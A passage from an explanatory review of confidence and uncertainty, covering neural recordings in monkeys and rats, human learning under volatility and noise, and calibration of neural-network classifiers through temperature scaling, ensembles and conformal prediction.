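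The model may be incomplete, because confidence can depend on evidence that comes too late to influence the first choice. Yeung and Summerfield describe an experiment by Resulaj and colleagues in which people reported the direction of moving dots by pushing a handle towards one of two targets. The dots disappeared as soon as the hand moved, yet people sometimes changed course, more often from the wrong target to the right one than the other way round. They must have been using evidence that their brains had not finished processing when the movement began.

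### Neurons that stay between two choices

To look for the running total in the brain, Kiani and Shadlen recorded from 70 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region of the parietal cortex active when a monkey plans an eye movement. Each LIP neuron responds most when the monkey plans to look at a particular part of the screen, called the neuron's response field. The researchers put one direction target in the response field and the other on the opposite side of the screen. While the monkey watched the dots, the neuron's firing rose if the monkey later chose the target in the response field and fell if it later chose the other.

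On trials where the monkey later took the safe target, firing stayed between these two levels. The difference was present before the safe target appeared, when the monkey could not yet know whether that option would be offered.

Firing varied significantly less across safe-target trials than across the pooled trials ending in the two direction choices, which suggests that the neurons were at an intermediate level on individual safe-target trials. If the intermediate average had come from high firing on half of the safe-target trials and low firing on the rest, firing would have varied as much as it did in the pooled trials.

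The firing of a single neuron also helped predict the monkey's choice on a given trial. The further the firing was from its middle level, in either direction, the less often the monkey took the safe target. The effect was only a few percentage points, but a single neuron is a tiny part of the population that presumably guides the choice. The effect remained after the researchers subtracted each neuron's average response to the coherence and direction of the dots, and it appeared when they repeated identical displays. Therefore, the difficulty of the display can't explain the link between firing and confidence.

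The monkeys may also have been thinking about the safe target before it appeared, since its position was the same throughout an experiment. The researchers tested this with 19 other recordings in which that position lay in the neuron's response field. Before the safe target appeared, the activity of these neurons didn't predict whether the monkey would choose it. This counts against the idea that attention had drifted to the safe target or that the monkey treated the task as a choice among three options from the start.

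### Adding evidence with an electrode

These recordings are correlational, like those from the visual cortex. In *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision*, Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues (2014) changed the evidence directly. They gave two monkeys the same kind of task and passed a weak electric current through an electrode in MT or MST, two visual areas that process motion. Nearby neurons in these areas tend to prefer the same direction, so a small current can activate a group that normally responds to, say, rightward motion.

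Earlier experiments had shown that such stimulation makes monkeys choose the preferred direction more often. Its effect on confidence was harder to predict, because the current produces neural activity quite unlike the response to a real image. The monkeys might have found the evidence strange and taken the safe target whenever the current was on.

With the current on, the monkeys behaved as if they had seen different dots. In the fitted model, the current had the same effect as adding about 11 percentage points of coherence in the preferred direction. The monkeys took the safe target less often when the dots really were moving that way, and more often when the dots moved the opposite way. Across 63 stimulation sites, the sizes of the shifts in direction choices and in safe choices had a correlation of 0.87. Overall, the monkeys did not take the safe target more often with the current on.

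The researchers also checked that a general loss of confidence would show up in the monkeys' choices. At eight sites they raised the current tenfold, which activated neurons with many different preferred directions and blurred the evidence. The monkeys became less accurate and chose the safe target on 49% of trials instead of 45%.

The experiment is strong evidence that choice and confidence draw on the same sensory signals. The reward depended on how the dots really moved, so the monkeys would have earned more by discounting the artificial evidence, but they did not. If the dots moved weakly to the left while the current added strong evidence for the right, a monkey could be confident in the wrong choice. The researchers stimulated areas that supply the evidence, so the result doesn't identify the neurons that turn evidence into confidence.

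### A signal hidden by the average

In the version of the task where a monkey can answer as soon as it is ready, the LIP neurons for the chosen target reach nearly the same average firing rate just before the eye movement, regardless of how strong the motion was or how long the monkey took. Motion strength and response time both predict accuracy well. Since neither has much effect on the average rate at that moment, the neurons' firing should carry little information about whether the choice is right, so LIP seems an unlikely place to find confidence.

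Many theorists have therefore tried to explain confidence by the evidence for the rejected option. They describe a decision as a race between two totals of evidence, one for each direction. The winning total always ends at its bound, so only the losing total's distance from its bound can vary, and a larger distance means a clearer decision.

Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, tested this idea by reanalysing recordings from two monkeys. Each of the eight sessions recorded between 54 and 203 neurons at once. They trained a decoder, which computed a weighted sum of the neurons' spike counts, to tell right choices from wrong ones. It used activity from a 100-millisecond window that ended 50 milliseconds before the eye movement. The decoder reached an AUROC of 0.72, and did better when the neurons represented the winning side of the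 race than when they represented the losing side.

The average had hidden systematic differences between the neurons. Some fired more after strong motion and quick decisions, while others fired more when the decision had taken longer. Suppose one neuron fires 30 spikes a second after an easy decision and 20 after a hard one, and another does the reverse. Their average is 25 both times, but the difference between them shows which kind of decision it was. In the recordings, one group of neurons mainly reflected motion strength and another mainly reflected time. Together, the average activity of each group predicted accuracy as well as the whole population did. The neurons thus carried the information about strength and time that an estimate of confidence requires.

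The monkeys in these recordings had no safe target and no other way to show confidence. A simple weighted sum could read out the information, but the recordings don't show whether the monkeys used it. The recordings also can't separate confidence from the expectation of a reward, since only right answers earned one.

### How long a rat should wait

A year before the first LIP study, Kepecs, Uchida and colleagues reported signs of confidence in rats' orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps animals predict rewards (*Neural correlates, computation and behavioural impact of decision confidence*, 2008). The rats sorted mixtures of two odours into two categories, and mixtures closer to the boundary were harder to classify. According to Yeung and Summerfield's summary, neurons in the region fired differently after right and wrong choices, before the rat learned the result.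 The difference remained when the researchers compared choices of equal difficulty, and the rat's recent rewards did not explain it.

Lak and colleagues designed a task to measure a rat's confidence by how long it would wait for water. The rat smelled a mixture of two odours at a central port, then went to a port on the left or right, depending on which odour was stronger. If it had chosen correctly, water arrived after a random delay of half a second to eight seconds. If it had chosen wrongly, no water came, but the rat got no signal that it had made a mistake, and it eventually gave up and started another trial. The researchers also withheld water after 10 to 15% of correct choices to measure how long a rat would wait when it was right.

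This design has two advantages over a safe option. Every trial includes a choice, and each measured waiting time indicates the rat's degree of confidence in that choice. Researchers can also use a rat's average waiting time to check whether it is merely drowsy or unmotivated, since either should make it less patient in general.

The best waiting time depends on confidence because silence at the port is itself evidence. As seconds pass without water, it becomes more likely that the choice was wrong and less likely that the water is just late. The rat should leave when waiting any longer would bring rewards more slowly than starting again. If C is its confidence when it arrives, τ is the time constant of the random delay and κ is the average number of rewards it earns per second, the best waiting time is

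T = τ × ln[ C / (1 − C) × (1 − κτ) / (κτ) ]

In the experiment, τ was 1.5 seconds. If a rat earns one reward every 15 seconds on average, κτ is 0.1. The rat should then wait 3.9 seconds if it starts out 60% confident and 6.6 seconds if it starts out 90% confident. In both cases it leaves when its confidence has fallen to 10%.

The rats' behaviour was close to what this model predicts. Accuracy rose with waiting time, from chance to nearly perfect. All ten rats were more accurate on long waits than on short ones for mixtures of similar difficulty. The rats waited longer after right choices than after wrong ones for the same mixture, whereas a rat that had only learned which mixtures are less often rewarded would wait equally long after both.

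### A disputed signature of confidence

The rats' waiting times showed a pattern that researchers have often treated as a sign of confidence. As the mixtures became easier, the rats waited longer after right choices and less time after wrong ones. The shorter waits after errors make sense if a rat's impression of a mixture varies randomly around the truth, and its confidence depends on how far that impression is from a 50:50 mixture. With a hard mixture, a wrong impression can easily land some way past the 50:50 boundary. With an easy one, the impression rarely crosses the boundary, and when it does, it usually lands just past it, so the rat has little confidence in its choice.

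However, an observer can compute confidence perfectly without showing this pattern. Suppose an observer has to tell apart two images it knows well, and fog makes some trials harder than others. The observer can see how thick the fog is and takes it into account. On clear days even a slightly misleading impression counts as good evidence, so confidence on errors rises as the task gets easier. The table compares each observer's average confidence at three levels of difficulty, assuming the noise follows a bell curve. The values for odours use the confidence formula from Lak and colleagues' model.

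| Accuracy | Odours: right choices | Odours: errors | Fog: right choices | Fog: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 79% | 71% | 71% | 64% |
| 84% | 84% | 68% | 87% | 71% |
| 98% | 93% | 63% | 98% | 75% |

People can also depart from the supposed signature. Zylberberg and Shadlen describe an experiment by van den Berg and colleagues in which people judged moving dots and reported their confidence at the same time. Confidence rose with motion strength on errors as well as on correct trials, and the signal decoded from monkey LIP showed the same pattern. This may be partly because people decide faster when motion is stronger and are more confident in quick answers.

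The pattern also isn't enough to show that a brain calculates the probability of being right. Li and Wang (2021), in *Adaptive neurons compute confidence in a decision network*, simulated neurons that respond to how quickly the activity of decision neurons rises. These neurons had no explicit representation of probability, yet their firing rose with the strength of the evidence on correct trials and fell with it on errors. The difference between the firing rates of two competing groups of decision neurons produced the same pattern. Even the raw distance between an impression and the boundary would produce it. In the rats, the pattern is good evidence against a rule based only on the difficulty of the mixture, but it doesn't establish what the brain computes.

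Masset, Ott and colleagues, in *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, propose a more demanding test, which is that a confidence signal that supports metacognition should be abstract. It should appear whatever the source of the information and guide more than one kind of behaviour. They report signals in single orbitofrontal neurons that generalise across senses and behaviours. These signals are harder to explain as a habit tied to a particular odour or port, though this evidence also comes from recordings.

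### Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex

To find out whether rats need this region to act on their confidence, Lak and colleagues silenced it with muscimol, a drug that temporarily suppresses neural activity. They implanted tubes in nine rats and later found under a microscope that the tubes had reached the intended part of the orbitofrontal cortex in four. These four rats received the drug on some days and a salt solution or no injection on others.

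With the region silenced, the four rats sorted odours as accurately as before. Their average waiting time did not change significantly across the group, although it did in one rat. But waiting times became a much poorer guide to accuracy, because the rats now gave up sooner after right choices and waited longer after wrong ones. An AUROC-based index of how well waiting times separated right choices from wrong ones fell in all four rats.

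These results rule out several simpler explanations. If the drug had blurred the rats' sense of smell, their accuracy should have dropped. If it had made them impatient or less interested in water, they should have waited less after every choice. A lost sense of time would not easily explain the result either, since their average wait stayed about the same. The rats still had the evidence they needed to choose well and were still willing to wait, but how long they waited depended less on whether their choice was likely to be right.

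A safe-option task would have made the result harder to interpret. Komura and colleagues had earlier silenced the pulvinar, a structure deep in the brain, and found that monkeys declined more gambles but judged the stimuli as well as before. Lak and colleagues point out that the monkeys might have become more averse to risk or less attentive. In Lak and colleagues' task, a general change like that should have shifted waiting times in the same direction after both right and wrong choices.

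Some rats had misplaced tubes, which allowed a comparison. In three of them, the drug went too far to the side of the target region and affected neither accuracy nor the pattern of waiting. In two others, it also reached an area that processes smell, and their accuracy fell. The effect on waiting without a change in accuracy therefore seems specific to the orbitofrontal cortex, although this conclusion rests on only four animals.

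The experiment does not show where confidence is first computed. The orbitofrontal cortex might calculate it, or it might receive an estimate from other regions and convert it into an expected reward that determines how long the rat waits. Lak and colleagues think it more likely that the areas that make the choice also compute confidence and pass it on, which would fit the findings in monkey LIP. If so, a rat with a silenced orbitofrontal cortex might still have a good estimate of whether it was right but be unable to use it to decide when to leave.

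## How uncertainty sets the speed of human learning

Rats use confidence to decide how long to wait for a reward, and people use it to decide how much to learn from a surprise. Someone who is unsure of an estimate should revise it more than someone who has good reason to trust it, and both should revise it less if single observations are unreliable. Adjusting learning in this way is a form of metacognitive control, though people may do it without noticing.

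Suppose that a commuter expects her bus journey to take 30 minutes. Her uncertainty about the average journey has a variance of 4, and individual journeys vary around that average with a variance of 12. Today's takes 38 minutes, a surprise of 8. The Kalman gain, a standard result in statistics, gives the fraction of the surprise by which she should move her estimate:

K = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

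Here K = 4 / (4 + 12) = 0.25, so her estimate rises by 2 minutes, to 32. If she has heard that roadworks may have started, she has reason to be less certain of her old estimate, because the average may have changed since her last trip. If this raises her prior variance to 12, K is 0.5 and the same surprise moves her estimate by 4 minutes. But if the roads were unchanged and journeys were more erratic, with a noise variance of 36, K would be 0.1 and she should move her estimate by only 0.8 minutes. This is the same rule as for combining sight and hearing, with her old estimate as one of the two cues.

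Each journey also reduces her uncertainty. In the first case, the variance falls from 4 to (1 − 0.25) × 4 = 3, so the next day's gain is 3/15 = 0.2. The day after, it is 0.17. If the average never changed, she would eventually almost stop learning. If the average instead drifts by a random amount each night, with a variance of 1, her uncertainty returns to 4 every morning and the gain stays at 0.25. Researchers call the variance of this drift volatility. The learning rate is the fraction of a surprise that learners add to their estimate.

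### Stable and volatile blocks

Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007), in *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, tested whether people learn faster when the world changes more often. In the task, as described in *Simultaneous representation of a spectrum of dynamically changing value estimates*, people chose repeatedly between a green and a blue option. Each option displayed the size of its reward, but people had to learn from experience how likely each was to give that reward. These probabilities stayed the same in a stable block and changed in a volatile one, and the experimenters did not tell people when the block changed.

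People used higher learning rates in the volatile block, which the review *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* calls the first evidence of this adjustment. Behrens and colleagues also compared people's choices with those of a Bayesian learner that estimated volatility from the outcomes. Although it had no adjustable learning parameters, the Bayesian learner predicted 87% of choices, slightly more than conventional models with one fitted learning rate per person (85%) or two (86%).

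In the brain scans, the learner's estimate of volatility matched the signal in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. The match appeared when people saw the outcome of each choice, which is when they would need the estimate to decide how much to learn. However, the location may depend on what is changing. Jiang, Beck and colleagues (2015), in *An insula-frontostriatal network mediates flexible cognitive control*, varied how much attentional control a task required and linked the volatility of that demand to the anterior insula.

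People sometimes adapt to volatility by choosing more randomly instead of learning faster. *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments* found that both adolescents and adults in a foraging task had lower learning rates in the volatile environment and made more random choices. Random choices help a forager discover that something has changed.

### Change or noise?

Behrens and colleagues varied volatility, but they could not vary noise independently, because when a reward either arrives or doesn't, its probability alone fixes how variable the outcomes are. The experiment therefore left out the harder problem of telling volatility from noise. Both produce surprises, but volatility should speed up learning and noise should slow it down. A 38-minute bus journey might mean roadworks, in which case the commuter should learn quickly from it, or a breakdown, in which case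 she should mostly ignore it.

The order of outcomes helps to distinguish volatility from noise, because volatility makes successive outcomes more alike and noise makes them less alike. If roadworks made today's journey long, tomorrow's will probably be long too, but after a breakdown it will probably be back to about 30 minutes. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, built a model that uses this difference to estimate volatility and noise together.

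In the model, change and noise are competing explanations for the same surprises, so damage to one estimate distorts the other. A learner that cannot detect noise attributes every surprise to change, so it learns faster instead of slower when outcomes become noisier. If it cannot detect change, it mistakes change for noise and slows down when it should learn faster.

Piray and Daw found this kind of reversal in older experiments on rats with damage to the central nucleus of the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain. After the experimenters changed which signals occurred together, intact rats learned faster than intact rats that had experienced no change. In rats with the damage, the change slowed learning. If the damage had only stopped the rats from adjusting their learning rate, the change should not have affected how fast they learned.

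The model also reconciles two findings that had seemed to conflict. Rats that had learned to expect a moderate shock after a tone adapted faster to a stronger shock if they had just heard a few tones without any shock. Yet animals rewarded on only half of the trials take longer to learn that rewards have stopped than animals rewarded on every trial. In the model, a few omissions after a reliable run suggest that something has changed, while rewards that were irregular from the start suggest noise. However, both results were already known, and a model with several hidden quantities has some freedom to fit them.

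Piray and Daw (2024), in *Computational processes of simultaneous learning of stochasticity and volatility in humans*, therefore ran a new experiment that varied both. Online, 223 people moved a bucket to catch bags of coins from a bird they couldn't see. They knew that the bird wandered and that wind could blow the bags off course, but not by how much. The bird's movement had a variance of 4 or 49 and the wind's effect a variance of 16 or 64, which made four blocks. Once uncertainty settles to a constant level, the Kalman gain gives these ideal learning rates:

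| | Weak wind (16) | Strong wind (64) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow bird (4) | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Fast bird (49) | 0.79 | 0.57 |

The task measures the learning rate directly, because each move of the bucket shows how much of the last miss a person tried to correct. On average, people raised their learning rate when the bird moved more and lowered it when the wind was stronger. They generally learned too fast, though, especially when the bird was slow. Their learning rate also rose after two misses in the same direction, which suggest that the bird has moved, and fell after two in opposite directions, which suggest wind.

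Many people did not follow the average pattern. About 30% raised their learning rate when the wind got stronger, and 35% lowered it when the bird moved more. Some of these reversals are probably measurement error, since each block gives only a rough estimate of one person's learning rate.

Fang and Piray (2026), in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, repeated the task with 2,532 people and found the same average effects. They selected 349 people who clearly responded to noise as if it were change and 315 who did the opposite. The first group scored higher on symptoms of anxiety and depression, and the second on gambling and related problems. This fits an earlier suggestion by Piray and Daw that anxious people mistake noise for change. But across the whole sample, response to noise was unrelated to anxiety and depression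 scores. People with more of these symptoms had higher learning rates overall. The evidence for a specific failure to recognise noise therefore depends on the selected groups.

### When people mistake noise for change

Pulcu and Browning, in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, got a less favourable result. Seventy people chose between two shapes, each of which won them some money and lost them some. The researchers varied volatility and noise separately, and kept the range of outcomes about the same in volatile blocks with little noise as in noisy blocks with little volatility. People learned faster when volatility was high. High noise did not slow their learning overall, and in the less volatile blocks it made them learn faster.

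One explanation is that people do estimate noise, but too crudely to separate it reliably from change. Pulcu and Browning started with an ideal learner that could represent many levels of volatility and noise, then reduced the number of levels until its choices resembled each person's. The reduced learner often classified noisy trials as volatile, and its learning rates were similar to the participants'. Some of this similarity is expected, because the researchers had fitted the learner to the same choices.

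The instructions may explain much of the difference between the two experiments. Piray and Daw told people about the bird and the wind, made them practise and tested their understanding. Pulcu and Browning told people that the better shape might change, but not that there were two kinds of uncertainty. A person who has never heard of the wind may reasonably read a large miss as a sudden move by the bird. People seem able to separate noise from change when they know that both exist, but may often confuse them when they have to discover that for themselves. The tasks also differed in other ways, so only an experiment that changed the instructions alone could show how much they matter.

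### Noradrenaline, acetylcholine and the pupil

In 2005, Yu and Dayan proposed that the brain signals the two kinds of uncertainty with different chemicals. In their account, acetylcholine signals expected uncertainty, the unreliability a learner already knows about, such as the usual variation in how long a bus journey takes. Noradrenaline signals unexpected uncertainty, which arises when outcomes differ so much from what the learner expected that the situation has probably changed. Small groups of cells deep in the brain release these chemicals across wide areas of the cortex, so either could adjust learning in many places at once.

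Most of the human evidence about noradrenaline is indirect and comes from pupil size. In monkeys, the pupil tends to widen when the locus coeruleus, the cortex's main source of noradrenaline, is more active. Several studies reviewed by Pulcu and Browning found larger pupils in volatile conditions than in stable ones, as the proposal predicts. But pupils also widen after surprises that don't involve a change, and one study found them smaller when outcomes were noisier. Pupil size also varies with activity in the basal forebrain, which supplies acetylcholine, so a wide pupil doesn't show which chemical is involved.

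In Pulcu and Browning's own experiment, pupils were larger in noisy blocks, and their size did not differ between more and less volatile blocks. The expected pattern appeared only when the researchers sorted trials by the reduced learner's estimates. Pupils were then larger when estimated volatility was high and when estimated noise was low. The researchers had tuned the learner to people's choices, not their pupils, so this is better evidence for the learner than the match in learning rates. It also suggests that pupil size reflects how much people revise their beliefs, rather than change alone, since revision depends on both volatility and noise.

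A single brain-wide signal of change also doesn't easily explain how people learn about wins and losses at the same time. *Affective bias as a rational response to the statistics of rewards* reports an experiment in which wins could be volatile while losses were stable, or the reverse. People learned faster from whichever was volatile. Noradrenaline might contribute to this adjustment, but something else would have to direct it to the volatile outcome.

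Drugs allow a more direct test. If noradrenaline signals change, blocking its effects should weaken people's response to volatility but not their response to noise. Methamphetamine is less informative because it increases dopamine as well as noradrenaline. *Methamphetamine-induced adaptation of learning rate dynamics depend on baseline performance* found that the drug's effect on how people adjust their learning rate depended on how well they performed without it, but this result can't show that either chemical sets the learning rate.

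### A simple code for confidence

To use the Kalman gain, a learner must track how precise its current estimate is. In *A non-monotonic code for event probability in the human brain*, Foucault, Bounmy and colleagues (2025) used a powerful brain scanner to look for a signal of this precision. Twenty-six people watched sequences of 420 striped patterns, each tilted one of two ways, and tried to track how likely each tilt was. The true probability jumped without warning, on average about once every 75 patterns. About every 22 patterns, they reported their estimate and their confidence in it. Confidence here means the precision of a learned estimate, whereas the orbitofrontal signals in rats concerned whether a choice was right.

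The researchers calculated the probability estimate and confidence that an ideal learner would have had after each pattern. They then tested two models of how brain activity might relate to these quantities. In a linear code, activity steadily rises or falls as the quantity increases. A more flexible model also allowed activity to peak at intermediate values or have several peaks.

The linear model explained activity related to confidence in large regions around the intraparietal sulcus, a groove towards the back of the brain, and the precentral sulcus, a groove near the motor cortex. The flexible model added no further regions. The linear model detected no signal for probability in the cortex, but the flexible model detected one in parts of the same regions and in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. The typical response to probability went up and down as the probability increased, which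 may be why earlier studies that tested only for a steady rise or fall had missed it.

Foucault and colleagues speculate that a steady code would make it easy for other areas to use confidence, because the overall level of activity would indicate how much to learn. Probability has no such natural direction in this task, since a right tilt is no better than a left one. They also suggest that regions involved in updating an estimate would be more active when confidence is low, because there is more updating to do. In that case, the scans might show learning itself rather than a signal that controls it.

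The analysis also depended on the ideal learner's confidence, which had a correlation of only 0.16 with the confidence people reported, compared with an average of 0.79 for probability estimates. The brain might track confidence better than people can report it, or the ideal learner might be a poor model of people's confidence. The scans were too slow to decode the signal on single trials, so the researchers could not check whether people learned more from the next pattern when the signal indicated low confidence.

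## Why image classifiers are overconfident and how their confidence is corrected

Neuroscientists have to infer a brain's confidence from recordings or behaviour, but an image classifier gives a probability with every answer, so researchers can compare its confidence directly with its accuracy. They often find that the confidence is higher than the accuracy.

### How scores become probabilities

Suppose that a classifier can choose among three labels for a picture, and that its final layer gives "cat" a score of 4, "dog" 2 and "fox" 1. Engineers call these scores logits. The softmax function turns the logit z_k of each label into a probability:

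p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j)

The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%, so the classifier outputs "cat" with 84% confidence.

The formula doesn't tie these probabilities to accuracy, and they add up to 1 even when none of the labels fits. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of a classifier that reads handwritten zip code digits. If it is given an image of a squashed bug on the page, it still has to divide 100% among the ten digits. Adding a "none of the above" label would not solve the problem, because developers can't collect examples of everything that might turn up.

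Training does favor accurate probabilities to some extent. Developers usually adjust the weights to reduce the log loss, which is −ln of the probability the network gave the correct label, averaged over the training images. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) point out in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* that this is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, so the true probabilities give the lowest expected loss. But training measures the loss only on the training images, and a large network can learn to label nearly all of those correctly. Confidence close to 100% then matches the network's accuracy on the training images but is too high for new ones.

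The three logits show how this happens. If the picture is a cat, the loss is −ln 0.844 = 0.17. Doubling the logits to 8, 4 and 2 raises the confidence to 98% and cuts the loss to 0.02 without changing the answer. Training can therefore keep pushing the logits apart after the network has labelled every training picture correctly. But if a new picture of a dog produces the original logits, doubling them raises the loss from 2.2 to 4.0.

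### Larger networks, worse probabilities

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana reported that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on tasks with two labels. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found that the larger, more accurate networks in use by then were no longer well calibrated. They compared LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. The average gap between confidence and accuracy (ECE) was 4.9% for LeNet and 16.5% for the ResNet.

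Most of the other networks tested had an ECE between 4% and 10%, including several that classified documents instead of images. The ECE was below 1% on a dataset of house numbers and one of news articles. The networks misclassified only 2% and 3% of these items, respectively, so their average confidence could exceed their accuracy by at most 2 or 3 percentage points.

Calibration was worse in deeper and wider networks, in networks that used batch normalization (a way of rescaling signals between layers), and in those with little weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Guo and colleagues say they can't claim these features cause miscalibration, but they did observe one network's probabilities get worse during training. Late in training, its log loss on new images rose while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have had good reason to continue.

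These measurements describe the networks of 2017, not today's classifiers. None of those networks was a transformer, the design used in current language models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) nevertheless credits Guo and colleagues with showing that transformers can be overconfident.

### Dividing by a temperature

If the logits are too far apart, a simple remedy is to divide them all by the same number, called the temperature (T). At T = 2, the logits 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probabilities become 63% for "cat", 23% for "dog" and 14% for "fox". The ranking stays the same because dividing by a positive number doesn't change the order of the logits, and a larger logit always gives a larger probability. The classifier therefore gives the same answers, with the same accuracy. A temperature above 1 lowers its confidence and one below 1 raises it.

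To choose T, developers use a validation set of labelled pictures that played no part in training the weights. They leave the weights alone and look for the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on these pictures, which takes a fraction of a second. Guo and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the ECE on new images:

| Images | Network | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.5% | 1.3% |
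| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| 200 species of birds | ResNet, 50 layers | 9.2% | 1.9% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | ResNet, 152 layers | 5.5% | 1.9% |

More flexible corrections often did worse. Matrix scaling, for example, calculates each new logit as a weighted sum of all the old ones plus a constant. For 200 species of birds, that takes 200 × 200 + 200 = 40,200 adjustable numbers, and the validation set had only 2,897 pictures. The correction fitted the quirks of those pictures and raised the ECE from 9.2% to 21.1%. Adjusting a single number removed most of the error, so the main problem was the overall scale of the networks' logits.

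Temperature scaling preserves the order of the labels for each picture, but it can change which pictures the classifier is most confident about. Setting T to 2 is equivalent to taking the square root of each probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1. For example, suppose the probabilities are 60%, 20% and 20% for one picture, and 58%, 42% and almost zero for another. At T = 2, the highest probability falls to 46% for the first picture and 54% for the second, so the classifier is now more confident about the second. With more than two labels, temperature scaling can therefore change the AUROC slightly. Discrimination could get better or worse, because developers choose T to correct the scale of the probabilities rather than their ranking across pictures.

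### Would another network agree?

Many settings of a network's weights fit the training images about equally well. These settings tend to give the same answers on familiar images but may give different answers on unfamiliar ones, where the training data constrain them less. Rescaling one network's confidence can't show whether another network that fits the training images equally well would have given a different answer.

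A Bayesian neural network treats each weight as uncertain. Researchers start with a probability distribution over the weights and update it with the training data. They then average the predictions of all possible networks, giving more influence to the more probable ones. The exact calculation isn't feasible for a modern network, so they approximate it. One method, variational inference, replaces the updated distribution with a simpler one that resembles it as closely as possible. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues warn that the results depend on the quality of the approximation and on the starting distribution, which researchers may choose for convenience.

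Dropout can estimate uncertainty with less computation. At each step of training, the software switches off some of the network's units at random, so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally leave all the units on after training, but Gal and Ghahramani proposed continuing to switch some off and running the same picture through the network several times. Each pass uses a slightly different network, and the spread of the answers indicates uncertainty, much as the spread of guesses does in the sampling account of the visual cortex. They interpreted this as approximate Bayesian inference. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubt this interpretation when developers fix the share of units to switch off without using the training data, because a Bayesian estimate has to depend on the data. They find it more plausible to interpret dropout as an average over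 many networks that share weights.

They propose training several separate networks instead, called a deep ensemble, and averaging their probabilities. All the networks learn from the same images, but each starts from different random weights and sees the images in a different order. They recommend five networks, which takes about five times as much computation in both training and use. Giving each network its own random sample of the data, another way to make the networks differ, made the predictions worse in their experiments. Such a sample, drawn with replacement, contains only about 63% of the distinct images, and deep networks usually do better with more data.

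### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

Suppose that the average prediction of a two-member ensemble is 50% "cat" and 50% "dog". Both members may be undecided, or one may be fairly sure of "cat" and the other of "dog". Entropy can distinguish these cases. The entropy of a set of probabilities is

H(p) = −Σ p_k ln p_k

Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all the labels are equally likely. For two labels, the maximum is ln 2, or about 0.69.

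Let p_mk be the probability that member m gives to label k, and p̄_k the average over all M members. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction. Writing out one p̄_k as an average gives

H(p̄) = −(1/M) Σ_m Σ_k p_mk ln p̄_k

Subtracting the mean of the members' own entropies leaves

H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) = (1/M) Σ_m Σ_k p_mk ln(p_mk / p̄_k)

For each member, the sum over k on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the member's prediction is from the average. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two are equal. Total entropy is therefore the mean entropy of the members plus their disagreement.

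| Member 1 | Member 2 | Total entropy | Mean entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

Researchers often interpret the mean entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. If this interpretation is right, more training data would help with the first picture in the table but not with the second.

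The algebra is exact, but this interpretation can be wrong. Five networks trained without any Swahili might all give *kichwa* a 50% chance of meaning "head". Their disagreement would be zero, so the split would count their ignorance as randomness. According to a research summary by IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, a model that makes this mistake will never indicate that it needs more training data. The summary describes research on networks with a built-in assumption of symmetry, such as that turning an object doesn't change what it is. That research introduces a measure of the confusion called "aleatoric bleed".

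The hidden variable in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* would cause a similar problem, because every member of an ensemble could miss it and they might all agree. Rudner and Toner point out that members can also share a confident mistake. Both parts of the entropy are then close to zero.

Disagreement also depends on choices unrelated to the picture. Switching off more units during dropout will usually make the answers more varied, even though what the network has learned hasn't changed. A review posted on an online forum, *Neural uncertainty estimation review article (for alignment)*, argues that disagreement measures how consistently a training procedure leads different networks to the same answer. Disagreement doesn't capture doubt about whether that procedure was the right one. High disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but a network may not have learned enough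 even when disagreement is low.

### A list with a guarantee

A doctor may find a short list of possible diagnoses more useful than a single diagnosis with a doubtful probability. Conformal prediction produces such a list, called a prediction set, and guarantees how often it will contain the right answer. A common version requires a trained classifier and some labelled pictures that it hasn't trained on. To get a 90% guarantee from 99 such pictures, a developer would:

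1. Record the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label of each picture.
2. Sort these probabilities from highest to lowest and use the 90th as a cutoff.
3. For each new picture, list every label whose probability is at least as high as the cutoff.

If the cutoff is 15%, a picture with probabilities of 84% for "cat", 11% for "dog" and 4% for "fox" gets a list containing only "cat". If the probabilities are 50%, 40% and 10%, the list contains "cat" and "dog".

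If the new picture comes from the same source as the other 99, the probability that the classifier gives its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being in the top 90. If it is, it reaches the cutoff, and the list includes the correct label. This guarantee doesn't require the classifier to be well calibrated, because the cutoff is based on its actual record on the 99 pictures.

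But the 90% is an average and may not apply to a particular picture. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 pictures are clear and 100 are foggy. The lists might contain the right label for 864 of the clear pictures (96%) and only 36 of the foggy ones (36%). The total is 900 out of 1,000, so the 90% target is met, but a user looking at a foggy picture has little reason to trust its list.

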